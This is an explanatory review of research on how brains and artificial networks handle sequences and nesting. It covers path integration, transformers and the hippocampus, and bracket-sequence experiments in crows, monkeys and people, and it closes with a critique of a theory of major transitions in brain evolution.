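Similar activity can mislead in another way. One group found that trained networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that these networks scored well partly because their activity was more varied, which makes a close statistical fit easier. They found that networks with more varied activity had better scores, and other groups have reported the same relationship for vision in monkeys and hearing in people. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be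 cautious about the percentages in the vision experiment too.

The evidence that path integration can be learned is very strong, since thousands of recurrent networks learned it. There is also some evidence that it generalizes, because certain networks kept working outside their arena. The same experiments rule out the claim that path integration requires grid cells. The calculations in the table support the weaker claim that grid cells are the best way to do it under certain assumptions.

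### Keeping a list in order

To remember a list, a system has to store which item came where. A recurrent network can do this by dividing its hidden state into slots, as Hewitt and colleagues did by hand for nested brackets. The simplest design moves everything along by one slot whenever a new item arrives:

| Item read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | – | – |
| B | B | A | – |
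| C | C | B | A |

To recall the list, the network reads slot 3, then moves the contents along again, returning the item in slot 3 to slot 1. Slot 3 then holds B, and after another move it holds C. The same connections move every item, so the network can handle new combinations, but the number of slots limits the length of the list.

Different slots can share the same units. Suppose two units store two items, a and b, each either 1 or −1. The first unit holds a + b and the second holds a − b. If a is 1 and b is −1, the units hold 0 and 2. Half the sum of the two units gives a, and half the difference gives b. Both units respond to both items, yet the items do not interfere with each other. Recording from either unit alone would not reveal the slots, so researchers have to look for them in the combined activity of many neurons.

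Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, report that recurrent networks trained to remember arbitrary sequences learn slots like those in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and short-term memory. Networks with an added external memory instead solve the same tasks by learning a path integrator like the one in and around the hippocampus. These networks only have to keep track of their place in the list, because they can store each item in the external memory with its place and use that place to find it later.

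Both kinds of network could do the task, but adding one part changed the method that training found. The result is therefore about how structure affects what a network learns, and it shows that neither slots nor an external memory is necessary for the task.

It is harder to judge how well the slots match the brain. *Reading positional codes with fMRI* describes neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that each respond to a particular position in a learned sequence, and cites decades of evidence that brains store an item's position separately from its identity. According to *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, some frontal neurons track an animal's progress toward a goal, wherever the goal is and however long the route.

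A network with slots could use both kinds of signal, but so could one with an external memory. A neuron that fires for the second item, whatever it is, marks the position but doesn't store the item. A slot requires a pattern of activity that depends on which item came second and lasts until the animal needs that item, and a different pattern that does the same for the first item. Whittington and Dorrell treat the prefrontal cortex as having such slots, but they admit that their broader thesis, that tasks and a few biological details largely determine the brain's methods, is far from proven.

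### Transformers and the hippocampus

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the cortex around it, is also based on a path integrator combined with an external memory. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) showed that this model is closely related to a transformer.

The model learns to predict what it will see next as it moves around. Suppose it sees a cat, goes north and sees a dog, goes east and sees a frog, goes south and sees a pig, and then goes west. It should predict the cat, even though it has never gone west from the pig. To do so, it must have learned that the four moves cancel out, which is true in any flat space.

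A recurrent network updates a location code g after each move. The model then multiplies every number in g by every number in the current observation x and stores the result as a memory p. Storing means adding the products of all pairs of numbers in p to one matrix of connection strengths, M. To recall something, the model multiplies a query q by that matrix, which works out as

qM = sum of (q·p) p over all stored memories

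Each memory comes back in proportion to its similarity to the query. If the query contains only a location, the similarity depends on how closely that location matches the stored ones. The recalled observation is then, apart from a constant factor,

sum of (current g · stored g) × stored x

This is attention with locations as the queries and keys, and observations as the values. A transformer also turns the similarities into weights that sum to one. In the example, the location code after the fourth move matches the one stored with the cat, so the cat gets the most weight. For simplicity, the derivation uses a single step of recall without a nonlinear function and assumes that certain other factors stay constant.

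The team also built the matching transformer. They restricted its queries and keys to position codes and its values to observations, limited its attention to past inputs, and replaced the usual fixed position codes with ones that a recurrent network updates after every move. After training, some of the position codes resembled grid cells. The units that computed the attention weights resembled place cells, because each was active in only a few places, and those places changed unpredictably in a new environment.

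The grid-like activity thus came from the recurrent part, which ordinary transformers do not have, so it would be misleading to cite this result as evidence that a standard language model works like a hippocampus.

Of the four claims, the derivation supports the one about expressivity, because it shows that attention can do nearly the same computation as this model's memory. The trained network adds evidence of learnability, since training produced grid-like codes. Neither result shows that a hippocampus must use attention, or that anything that uses attention must resemble a hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues say they proved a relationship between transformers and models of the hippocampus, so what it reveals about the brain depends on how good those models are.

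The mathematics is also weak evidence about anatomy. In the recall equation, the left side stores all memories in one matrix of fixed size, while the right side keeps a growing list with a separate record for each memory. Both sides give the same answer, so we cannot tell from the answer which arrangement a brain has. With the transformer's weighting, the memories no longer fit into a single matrix in this way. One proposal for how neurons could implement this weighting needs a separate neuron for every memory.

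The link also does not show where in the brain this computation would happen. Transformer activity predicts activity in the brain's language areas, but people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand speech. Whittington and colleagues therefore suggest that other parts of the cortex might do something similar with their own short-term memories. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise describes the analogy as functional rather than anatomical, since both systems link separate items and retrieve them from partial cues.

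*Thinking about thinking*, an essay in The Transmitter, illustrates how much the brain's anatomy could differ from a transformer's. It proposes that the cortex keeps recent context in traveling waves of activity that briefly change the strength of connections along the way, whereas a transformer keeps it in one long input. Researchers have observed these waves but have not established what they do.

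## Nested sequences in human, monkey and crow brains

Researchers can test nesting in animals without language by teaching them to touch symbols on a screen in a certain order. Monkeys and crows have both produced nested sequences in such tests. Crows are more interesting for comparing brains because their brains are built very differently from mammal brains.

### The bracket task

Many earlier animal experiments used strings of n a's followed by n b's, which a subject can handle by counting. *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) used brackets instead, so each symbol had its own partner.

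Four brackets appear at random places on a screen. The subject learns by trial and error to touch them in the order { ( ) } and then learns a second order, { [ ] }. In the test, the round and square brackets appear together for the first time. Any order earns the reward, so the test doesn't teach the subject which order the researchers are looking for.

There are 24 possible orders, and three kinds of answer matter:

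| Answer | Orders | Simplest habit that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Center-embedded (nested) | ( [ ] ) or [ ] | putting one pair inside the other |
| Crossed | ( [ ) ] or [ ( ] ) | touching opening brackets first and closing ones last |
| Tail-embedded | [ ] or [ ] | following each opening bracket with its partner |

Random touching would produce each kind of answer about 8% of the time. A subject who had learned only that opening brackets come first would give nested and crossed answers equally often, so the important question is whether nested answers outnumber crossed ones.

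### Monkeys, children and adults

Ferrigno and colleagues tested three rhesus macaques, 50 children aged three to five, 10 U.S. adults and 37 adults from the Tsimane', an Indigenous group in Bolivia. Two years later, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, gave the same task to two carrion crows. The percentages below are shares of all test answers:

| Group | Nested | Crossed |
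|---|---|---|
| U.S. adults | 93% | at most 7% |
| Tsimane' adults | 63% | 22% |
| Children | 43% | 17% |
| Macaques, first test | 26% | 28% |
| Macaques, after two more training lists | 25% | 10% |
| Crows | 38% | 18% |

The human figures include only people who had learned the training lists.

In their first test, the macaques gave nested answers more often than chance but no more often than crossed ones, so they had probably learned only roughly where each bracket belonged. They had practiced enough, averaging 1,368 trials per list, and were more accurate than the children on the training lists.

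After two more lists, nested answers clearly outnumbered crossed ones. Crossed answers had declined, partly because one monkey had switched to tail-embedded answers, but nested answers had not become more common. The other two monkeys gave nested answers in 48 of 150 trials and crossed answers in 15.

Ferrigno and colleagues then gave the monkeys 30 new sets of brackets. Nested answers outnumbered crossed ones by 135 to 109, but only one monkey showed a clear preference. The paper reports a group p-value of 0.05 from a two-sided test, but that value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.11. The evidence that monkeys can apply the pattern to new symbols therefore comes mainly from one animal.

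### Two crows

The crows had never done a sequencing task, so they first learned to peck four photographs in order. They then took about eight days to learn each bracket list. In the test, they gave 80 nested, 38 crossed and 17 tail-embedded answers. The other 77 answers fitted none of these patterns.

Liao and colleagues conclude that crows perform about as well as young children. Of the crows' nested and crossed answers, 68% were nested, compared with 72% of the children's. The macaques also reached 72% after their extra training. The children had at most 20 practice trials per list, so these similar scores do not mean that the groups learned equally easily.

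In a second experiment, the crows learned the sequences < [ ] > and [ ( ) ] and then received the angle and round brackets together. This time, 73% of their answers were nested, nearly all in the order < ( ) >. Memory for positions is enough to explain this, because in training the angle brackets had always come first and last, and the round brackets second and third. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the crows may have relied on positions here.

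### How simple habits can produce nested answers

Position memory alone cannot explain the first experiment, because it would produce equal numbers of nested and crossed answers. The psychologists Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot proposed that the crows combined position memory with learned links between neighboring symbols. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, defend this explanation. It relies on the fact that every closing bracket in the display had a border and no opening bracket did.

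| Peck | What the crow has learned | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | symbols with borders never come first | ( |
| 2 | symbols with borders never come second | [ |
| 3 | ] always comes right after [ | ] |
| 4 | never peck a symbol twice | ) |

The result is perfectly nested, but the crow never has to match the last bracket with the first, because the last bracket is the only one left to peck. The crow can do this without a stack, as long as it knows which symbol it has just pecked and which ones remain.

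Rey and colleagues had made a similar argument in a 2012 study of baboons, which Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human* also mentions. The baboons learned which shapes belonged together in pairs. When two pairs were combined, the baboons tended to respond in nested order (a1, a2, b2, b1). Seeing a2 had just reminded them of b2, so they chose b2 first and then b1. Ferrigno and colleagues object that the study did not test the baboons on new combinations with a free choice of order, which could have shown whether they were using learned links or a general rule.

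In the Scientific American article, Liao pointed out in reply to Rey that, even with the borders, a crow that knew only that opening brackets come first would have given as many crossed answers as nested ones. This is a good argument against an explanation based on positions alone, but it doesn't rule out the combined explanation, in which the link from [ to ] accounts for the difference. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Suggest a New Layer to Crows' Cognitive Complexity*, Noam Chomsky was not convinced that either the monkeys or the crows had understood recursion.

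### The test with three pairs

Liao and colleagues' stronger argument comes from a third experiment, in which the crows learned two lists of three pairs each. Capital letters stand for opening brackets here, and small letters for their partners:

- List 1: A B C c b a
- List 2: D E F f e d

Six symbols can be touched in 720 orders, only six of which are nested, so random pecking would produce a nested answer less than 1% of the time. The crows gave nested answers in 579 of 1,343 tests (43%) and crossed answers in only 14.

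Some tests replaced a pair with the pair from the same position in the other list, as in A B F f b a. A crow could solve these by remembering positions, and 65% of the answers were nested. Other tests combined two pairs from the same position, such as the outer pairs A–a and D–d, with a third pair, and 31% of the answers were nested. Liao and colleagues consider the nested answers in these tests compelling evidence of a recursive strategy, because a crow could not put both pairs in their remembered positions.

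However, random pecking is the wrong comparison. Suppose a crow remembers only positions and receives A, D and B with their partners. A and D tie for first place, and their partners tie for last, which leaves four possible orders:

| Order | Nested? |
|---|---|
| A D B b d a | yes |
| D A B b a d | yes |
| A D B b a d | no |
| D A B b d a | no |

Such a crow would give a nested answer half the time. The real crows also made other mistakes, which limited them to 65% even when the positions did not conflict. Half of 65% is about 32%, which is almost exactly what they achieved, so these totals do not show that the crows did more than remember positions.

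Other evidence could still count against position memory. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on positions did not fit the crows' answers. The most direct check is to count how often the crows chose an order like A D B b a d, because position memory would make that order as likely as the nested one. The 14 crossed answers are strong evidence against position memory only if that category includes answers in which just two of the three pairs cross.

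Liao and colleagues also argue that links between neighboring brackets could not have helped with two outer pairs and a middle pair, because none of these opening brackets had led directly to its partner in training. This is true of the three-pair lists, but both middle pairs had been inner pairs in the earlier experiments, where the crows had learned to go straight from B to b and from E to e.

These results are also a problem for the combined explanation. It predicts that tests with two inner pairs are easier than tests with two outer pairs, because inner partners are neighbors. But 46% of the answers were nested when the researchers varied the inner pairs and 41% when they varied the outer pairs, and the difference was not reliable. Lind and Jon-And say only that the third experiment probably has the same explanation as the first, without working through it.

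A test in which a crow has pecked A, D, B and b would separate the explanations. The crow's training on list 1 favors a as the next symbol, because a always followed b, but nesting requires d. A crow that consistently chose d would be keeping track of which unclosed pair it had opened last.

### Learning a sequence one step at a time

Lind and Jon-And's criticism goes beyond brackets. They argue that animals can learn long sequences of actions without remembering the sequence as a whole.

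In these models, an animal learns both how good an action is in a given situation and how good it is to reach that situation. A gull that finds food in a bag of crisps learns to open such bags. The sight of a bag then becomes rewarding too, so the gull learns actions that lead it to another bag. The animal can choose each action from the current situation alone, because its previous action has already changed what it sees.

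This keeps memory simple, but finding a long sequence by chance is still hard. An animal with 10 possible actions would need about 1,000 attempts to find a particular sequence of three actions, and about 10 billion to find a sequence of 10. Training avoids much of this search. In the bracket task, a wrong peck ended the trial immediately, so the crow could learn each choice separately.

A review of more than 100 experiments found that animals' performance in remembering what they have seen or heard fits a memory of fading traces, in which recent items are simply stronger. Zebra finches, for example, learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to patterns such as AAB and BBA. They then mostly did not respond to ABBA, although it begins and ends with the same sound, as the rewarded patterns did. Its last three sounds, BBA, matched a pattern they had learned to ignore.

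*Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) disputes a related argument by Lind and Jon-And that animals cannot simulate events in their minds. It cites evidence from mammals and birds, including brain activity during sleep and maps that predict what comes next. If the paper is right, animals can do more than learn one step at a time, but that wouldn't show that the crows did so with brackets.

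### People may not use a stack either

The same doubts apply to the human results. The finite-state rule "first shape, second shape, partner of the second, partner of the first" is enough for exactly two nested pairs.

A stricter test uses sequences nested more deeply than those in training. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people learned sequences with one to three levels, and about 40% of them correctly handled the first four-level sequence. Liao and colleagues did not try this with crows, partly because even children find it hard to extend a nested pattern to deeper levels.

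In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) tested 100 adults with blue and red shapes. After training on sequences of four shapes, the adults received new sets of four, six and eight. Half had to produce nested sequences and half crossed ones.

The researchers compared a stack with a queue, a memory in which the first item stored is the first retrieved. A person who has touched four blue shapes must then touch their red partners. For a crossed sequence, a queue gives the blue shapes in the right order. For a nested sequence, a person using a queue has to search through all four items to reach the last, then through three, then two, then one, so the pauses between touches should get shorter. With a stack, the next item is always on top, so the person doesn't have to search.

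People learned the crossed sequences more easily than the nested ones. The timing of their touches and the computer models both suggested that they used a queue for both kinds of sequence, and the team found no evidence of a stack. This fits the comparison of German and Dutch sentences, in which people also found crossed pairs easier. But the task used shapes rather than words, so people may process sentences differently.

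Part of the earlier bracket study's evidence for a stack was that children with better memory for spoken numbers gave a larger share of nested answers. Searching through a queue also takes memory, so it would produce the same correlation.

### Rhythms in orangutan calls

Some researchers look for nesting in animals' natural behavior instead. In *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025) studied the alarm calls of seven wild females in Sumatra. An experimenter crawled along the forest floor under a sheet with a tiger print or another pattern, and the team made 14 recordings of the orangutans' responses.

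De Gregorio and colleagues grouped the calls by the silences between them. Gaps of up to 0.2 seconds joined calls into combinations, gaps of up to 2 seconds joined combinations into bouts, and gaps of up to 20 seconds joined bouts into series. The timing tended to be regular at all three levels, with average intervals of about 0.3, 1.1 and 8.7 seconds. They interpret this as three regular rhythms, each nested in the next, produced by applying a recursive operation twice.

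The orangutan calls may well have three layers of rhythm, but hierarchy can exist without recursion. A clock that ticks every second, chimes every quarter of an hour and strikes every hour also has three nested rhythms, and separate mechanisms can produce them. An orangutan might likewise have one mechanism for timing individual calls and another for pausing between groups of them.

De Gregorio and colleagues themselves suggest that the longest pauses might give the animals time to rest or watch for danger. To support the claim of recursion, researchers would need evidence that the same process produces all three levels, such as a change in one level that alters the others in the same way.

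### Brain regions that respond to nesting

In people, two regions on the left side of the brain repeatedly respond more strongly to nested or otherwise hierarchical sequences than to simpler ones. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* (Nakai, Daikoku and Oseki, 2026) identifies them as the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of Broca's area, and the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove farther back, in the temporal lobe.

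The frontal region responds more to artificial sequences from grammars that need a stack than to those from finite-state grammars. It also responds to sentence structure when invented words replace real ones, so meaning alone cannot explain its activity. Activity in both regions increases with the size of the phrases people read. Recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface also show that this activity varies with the number of phrases still open, much like the activity of some units in the LSTM that learned English.

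These findings show where the brain responds to structure but not how it stores it. More open phrases mean more to remember, whether the memory is a stack, a queue or something else. Most of these studies also measure brain activity without changing it, so they cannot show that the regions are necessary for nesting.

Researchers also disagree about how general the mechanism is. Nakai and colleagues emphasize that language, music and mathematics activate overlapping areas, particularly in the inferior frontal gyrus. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that several distinct circuits handle nested structures in these domains. Both could be right, because separate circuits can lie close together and a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons.

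### What the crows add

Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 320 million years. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of neurons. Liao and colleagues conclude from the crows' success that a layered neocortex is not strictly necessary for recursive processing.

A single exception disproves a claim that something is necessary, so two crows are enough for this argument. The small sample is a problem only for claims about crows in general.

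The crows arranged two or three pairs of visible brackets in nested order much more often than chance, so a six-layered cortex is not necessary for that task, even if they relied entirely on positions and learned links. It is uncertain whether they used "recursive processing", because the experiments have not yet convincingly ruled out those other explanations.

Crows lack a layered cortex, but their brains resemble those of mammals in some other ways. *Bridging the fields of cognition and birdsong with corvids* (Liao, Moll and Nieder, 2025) describes a region of the crow's pallium, the nidopallium caudolaterale, that receives information from sensory areas, connects to regions involved in memory and emotion, and sends signals directly to motor areas. Researchers often compare it with the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which has similar connections. Crows also have very densely packed neurons.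 A raven has about as many neurons in its pallium as a capuchin monkey, although the monkey's brain weighs four times as much.

Birds and primates may therefore use similar circuits in differently shaped brains, or different circuits that produce the same results. Their common ancestor may already have had the ability, or each group may have evolved it separately. Liao mentions both possibilities, and the behavior of one bird species is not enough to tell which is correct. Testing more birds, reptiles and mammals would help show how widespread the ability is.

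Recordings from the crow's nidopallium during the bracket task would help show which method crows use. If crows keep a record of open pairs, their neurons should carry information about the order of the opening brackets until they choose the closing ones. Crows that rely on positions and links between neighboring brackets don't need that information.

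## Feedback and parallel streams as steps in brain evolution

Barron and colleagues classify brains by how information flows through them. They put crows and monkeys in the same class, although their brains look very different, because birds and mammals both seem to process information in several interacting parallel loops. It hardly matters for this classification that neurons form clusters in birds and layers in mammals.

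### Five ways to organize a nervous system

The theory proposes five architectures, each building on the one before:

| Architecture | Example | Flow of information | Abilities it opens up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | hydra | local links between sensors and muscles | coordinating a larger body; the simplest forms of learning |
| Centralized | flatworm | mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | combining several senses; learning that depends on context |
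| Recurrent | honeybee | loops between sensory areas and areas that prepare movement | working memory, attention, linking events separated in time |
| Laminated | crow | several loops that run in parallel and interact | long sequences of actions; predictions over different timescales |
| Reflective | human | as above, but the brain can also change the flow itself | language, new methods for new tasks |

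The hydra, a small relative of the jellyfish, has a net of neurons but no brain. Three separate groups of neurons each control one behavior: one makes the body narrower, one contracts it into a ball and one stretches it in response to light. A flatworm has a brain in its head, close to its main sense organs. The brain sends commands down the body through nerve cords. Signals from different senses meet in the brain, so the worm can learn about combinations of signals.

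The step from worm to fly is a matter of degree, because the nematode's brain also has some feedback loops. In the fly's brain, these loops dominate. One use of them is to cancel out the effects of an animal's own movements. When a fly turns, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes. If its visual areas receive a copy of the command to turn, they can subtract the expected motion, and whatever still seems to move is probably moving by itself.

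Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, have the laminated architecture. In mammals, loops between the cortex and a group of deeper structures called the basal ganglia select a goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach it. With practice, some control shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum. Parallel pathways also overlap in what they do, so one can take on a new function while another continues the old one.

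In computer science, "reflection" is a program's ability to read and change its own code. Barron and colleagues suggest that the human brain can represent its own flow of information and reorganize it to suit a task. They leave open whether this ability or language came first. Reflection is the least precise of the five categories. Someone with a wiring diagram could look for a central brain or for loops, but it is unclear what wiring would reveal reflection.

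A brain architecture that evolved later is not necessarily better. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee can find its way around after a few short learning flights. For a small animal with a short life, the drawbacks of a more flexible brain may outweigh the benefits.

### Why the theory starts from structure

The idea of a "major transition" comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who used it in 1995 for changes such as the step from single cells to many-celled bodies. These changes affected what could evolve afterwards.

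Most attempts to apply the idea to minds start from abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, divided creatures into those that adapt only by natural selection, those that also learn from reward, those that also try out actions in their heads, and those that also use language. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) proposes 13 hypotheses about abilities that appeared in the lineage leading to humans.

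Barron and colleagues object to such lists for several reasons. Researchers disagree about which abilities are basic and which derive from others, and they tend to pick the ones that make humans special. Ordinary natural selection also explains any ability that was useful as soon as it appeared, so there is no need to speak of a transition. But if an ability was useful mainly because of what it later made possible, its origin remains unexplained, because natural selection can't favor an ability for its future benefits.

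One proposal is that a new structure first spread because it did an old job using less energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, so small savings can matter. Centralization, for example, reduces the number of connections needed. Linking ten parts of a body directly to one another takes 45 connections, while linking each of them to a central hub takes ten. Adding an eleventh part would take ten more connections without the hub, but only one with it.

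Klein (2022), in *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, applies this reasoning to loops. Feedforward networks can approximate the same functions as networks with loops, so it is not obvious why loops should evolve. Klein attributes their evolution to competition for resources such as time, space and energy, since a circuit with loops can work with fewer neurons. The first animals with loops might have had no new abilities, but their descendants could evolve abilities that would previously have required too many resources.

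This avoids the dilemma, but it makes the theory hard to test on living animals. Two species on either side of a transition may behave alike, and a difference in behavior may have evolved long after the difference in wiring. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that they explain only how the transitions could have happened, since brains do not fossilize. The claim that some kinds of network need fewer units for a given task is easier to check, because researchers can count the units.

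### Placing brains on the ladder of automata

Klein and Barron (2024), in *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata*, propose comparing the architectures by placing each one in a hierarchy of abstract machines, from finite-state automata upward. They base the placement on results about artificial networks. If a type of network can recognize a certain class of patterns, a brain with the same type of wiring belongs at the corresponding level.

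*Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, a blog post by a developer of sequence-learning tests, places the nerve net and the central brain at the same computational level, since both are finite-state. In its account, the next step, recurrence, adds memory over time. The post mentions more abstract representations for lamination and self-monitoring for reflection, but doesn't name a type of machine for either.

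The middle step is the problem, because "recurrent" means different things for networks and for brains. A network is recurrent if it has at least one loop. The network results therefore give no reason to rank the nematode below the fly, although the theory puts a major transition between them.

Networks with loops can also be on different rungs, as LSTMs and GRUs are. So even if we know a brain is full of loops, we can't tell its rung without also knowing how its neurons store and update information.

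Inferring the architecture from behavior is no more reliable. A Venus flytrap counts touches before it closes, and *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* finds that modeling this requires a machine that can check whether something has happened a certain number of times. The plant has no neurons, so we can't infer neural wiring from its place in the computational hierarchy.

Higher up, the main question is whether any brain has a stack. In *Toward a Computational Framework for Cognitive Biology*, Fitch (2014) argues that people tend to infer tree structures from sequences, that most other species do not, and that inferring them requires some neural equivalent of a stack. His claims about people and other species have since become less certain, because some adults seemed to use a queue instead of a stack and crows produced nested sequences.

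The blog post describes a 2016 proposal by Rodriguez and Granger for where the brain could have a stack. They suggested that the hippocampus stores items when it replays recent activity forward and retrieves them when it replays the activity backward. Backward replay does return the latest item first, as a stack should. But a stack must also remove each item after it is used and keep the rest in place while new items arrive, and replay alone doesn't show that the hippocampus does this.

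The finite-state level can itself be divided into sublevels. In *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy*, Rogers and Pullum (2011) argue that tests of these sublevels are likely to reveal more about differences between humans and other species than tests of the boundary between the finite-state level and the level above it.

### Eight hundred networks and seven types of grammar

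Voudouris and colleagues, including Barron, Halina and Klein, tested the theory on artificial networks using both the finer and the higher rungs. They built 800 networks with 32 to 512 units in one to three layers. The networks were feedforward, plain recurrent or GRUs, which have gates. Each type came in two versions, one of which was "laminated", meaning that its hidden layers formed two separate streams that joined only at the end.

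For each grammar, the team generated 500 correct and 500 incorrect 12-letter strings from a six-letter alphabet. The team then trained the networks on 800 of these strings and tested them on the other 200. A feedforward network always received the whole string at once. A recurrent network received it through a window that moved one letter at a time, and the team tried every window size from 1 to 12 letters.

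The table shows the estimated share of test strings that each type classified correctly, after adjusting for size and other differences. The first five grammars are finite-state.

| Grammar | What makes a string correct | Feedforward | Plain recurrent | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | only permitted short sequences occur | 96.5% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Locally testable | certain sequences must also occur | 91.2% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
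| Threshold testable | these must occur exactly once | 92.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| Threshold testable with order | these must also come in a set order | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| Full finite-state | the number of repeats is a multiple of 2 or of 3 | 86.8% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| Context-free | the two halves match | 92.5% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Context-sensitive | the three thirds match | 92.8% | 93.2% | 96.5% |

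Gated networks did best on every grammar. They led feedforward networks by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest leads on the last three. Plain recurrent networks generally did no better than feedforward ones. Their estimates were higher on only two grammars, by less than half a percentage point.

Splitting the network into two streams gave no overall advantage. It raised accuracy by 0.08 points in feedforward networks, but lowered it by 0.07 points in gated networks and 0.86 points in plain recurrent networks.

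Window size mattered more than these averages suggest. Small windows worked best on the simpler grammars and larger ones on the last three. On the full finite-state grammars, recurrent networks with small windows did very poorly.

### Does this resemble a major transition?

Voudouris and colleagues see three signs of a major transition in recurrent networks: the networks can take in a string piece by piece as well as all at once, they perform better on complex grammars, and they are hard to train. The team compares this difficulty to the barrier that makes evolutionary transitions rare and hard to reverse.

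The first sign is real, but it follows from what a loop is, so no experiment was needed to find it. The second sign is the important one, and its effect is small. Accuracy was already high, so the gated networks' lead of 3.7 points on the last grammar means they made only about half as many errors as the feedforward networks. Still, the feedforward networks got almost 93% right on a grammar that is supposed to be far beyond them. This is a difference in degree, whereas the theory is about changes in what is possible at all. The blog post goes further than the team, saying that the gap "widens sharply" at higher levels and that this confirms real limits on what the architectures can compute.

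The feedforward networks succeeded largely because the strings had a fixed length, so a network could check letters at known positions without a counter or a stack.

Some of the strings were even easier than that. In one context-free task, the networks had to distinguish strings whose second half repeated the first, such as abcdefabcdef, from strings whose second half mirrored it, such as abcdeffedcba. The two middle letters are always the same in a mirrored string, but in a repeated string they are the same only if the half begins and ends with the same letter. If that happens one time in six, a network using only the two middle letters would be right about 92% of the time.

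In another task, the first letter had to form a legal pair with the seventh, the second with the eighth, and so on. All the pairs in an incorrect string were illegal, so checking one pair was enough to tell whether a string was correct. These pairs also cross instead of nesting, so a stack could not handle them in strings of unlimited length.

Accuracy did not fall steadily as the grammars moved up the Chomsky hierarchy, as it should have if each level had been harder than the last. Feedforward and gated networks both had their second-best scores on the context-sensitive grammar, the highest level tested. Gated networks also had their largest lead there, although a GRU with finite precision cannot master such a grammar at every string length. The experiment therefore measured how easily networks learn certain sets of short strings, which is useful to know but different from the grammars'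 level in the hierarchy.

Voudouris and colleagues tested only strings of the length used in training. Longer test strings, like those of Delétang and colleagues, would have distinguished between the two.

Part of the gated networks' lead may come from their extra weights. The team compared networks with the same number of units, but a GRU has about three times as many weights per unit as a plain recurrent network, because each of its two gates has its own set.

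Second, the statistical adjustment included window size, which was always 12 for feedforward networks. If the estimates assume an average window for all three types, as such models usually do, they describe feedforward networks with a window size that none of them had. Their performance would have to be extrapolated from how recurrent networks responded to smaller windows. Since smaller windows helped on simple grammars and hurt on complex ones, the estimates for feedforward networks would be too high on simple grammars and too low on complex ones. This alone would make the advantage of gated networks appear to grow with complexity. Comparing the raw scores of networks with the same window would show how much of the pattern remains.

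The third sign, difficult training, fits the idea of a barrier but causes a problem for the theory. If the first loops in evolution resembled plain recurrent networks, they would usually have made animals slightly worse at tasks like these. Needing fewer neurons could have made up for this, but the team compared accuracy at equal size and did not measure how small each type could be at equal accuracy. The experiment also did not test whether a transition is hard to reverse.

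### The team's replies

The team anticipates some of these objections. They say they wanted to find out what networks of a given size can learn in limited time, not what they could do in principle or on longer strings. This is reasonable, since animals also have limited time and small brains. The results support a claim about the learnability of these short strings by networks with gates as well as loops.

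They also accept that an architecture's advantage depends on details, and that plain recurrent networks might generalize better than GRUs under ideal training. They consider these details less important than the broad conclusion that the pattern of connections makes a difference. But gates are one such detail, and recurrent networks beat feedforward ones only when they had gates. The team's claim in the discussion that both plain and gated recurrent networks had an advantage over feedforward ones does not match its own results.

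They also argue that the theory should predict small effects on simple grammars. Much of what an animal meets in nature is about as complex as the simpler grammars, where a more complex brain gains little. This would explain why animals with simple nervous systems are still so common. The idea is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, since the more complex grammars were not reliably harder.

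The paper offers several explanations for its findings on lamination. Parallel streams may need an additional mechanism to coordinate them, and they may help only with harder tasks, such as handling longer strings, learning songs or making tools. Brains also face different resource limits than artificial networks do.

The first explanation is the most convincing, because the theory defines lamination as parallel streams that interact, so that one stream can change what another does, but the two streams in the networks could not exchange anything before the final layer. The experiment therefore tested the effect of removing connections, and its result provides little evidence about the architecture of a bird or a mammal.

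The negative result may be better for the theory than the team suggests. Two fully connected layers of 200 units have 40,000 connections between them, and splitting both layers into separate halves leaves 20,000. If the networks had the same number of units with and without the split, the laminated ones did almost as well with far fewer connections. According to the theory, new architectures spread because they do the same work with fewer resources, and a network that loses half its connections and less than one point of accuracy might qualify.

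### Transitions in learning instead of wiring

The best-developed alternative defines the steps by what animals can learn. In *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) treat any system that can learn as cognitive and also propose five transitions. The two lists can be lined up roughly as follows:

| Step | By architecture | By learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | decentralized | first learning with neurons |
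| 2 | centralized | limited associative learning |
| 3 | recurrent | unlimited associative learning |
| 4 | laminated | imagination and planning |
| 5 | reflective | symbols and culture |

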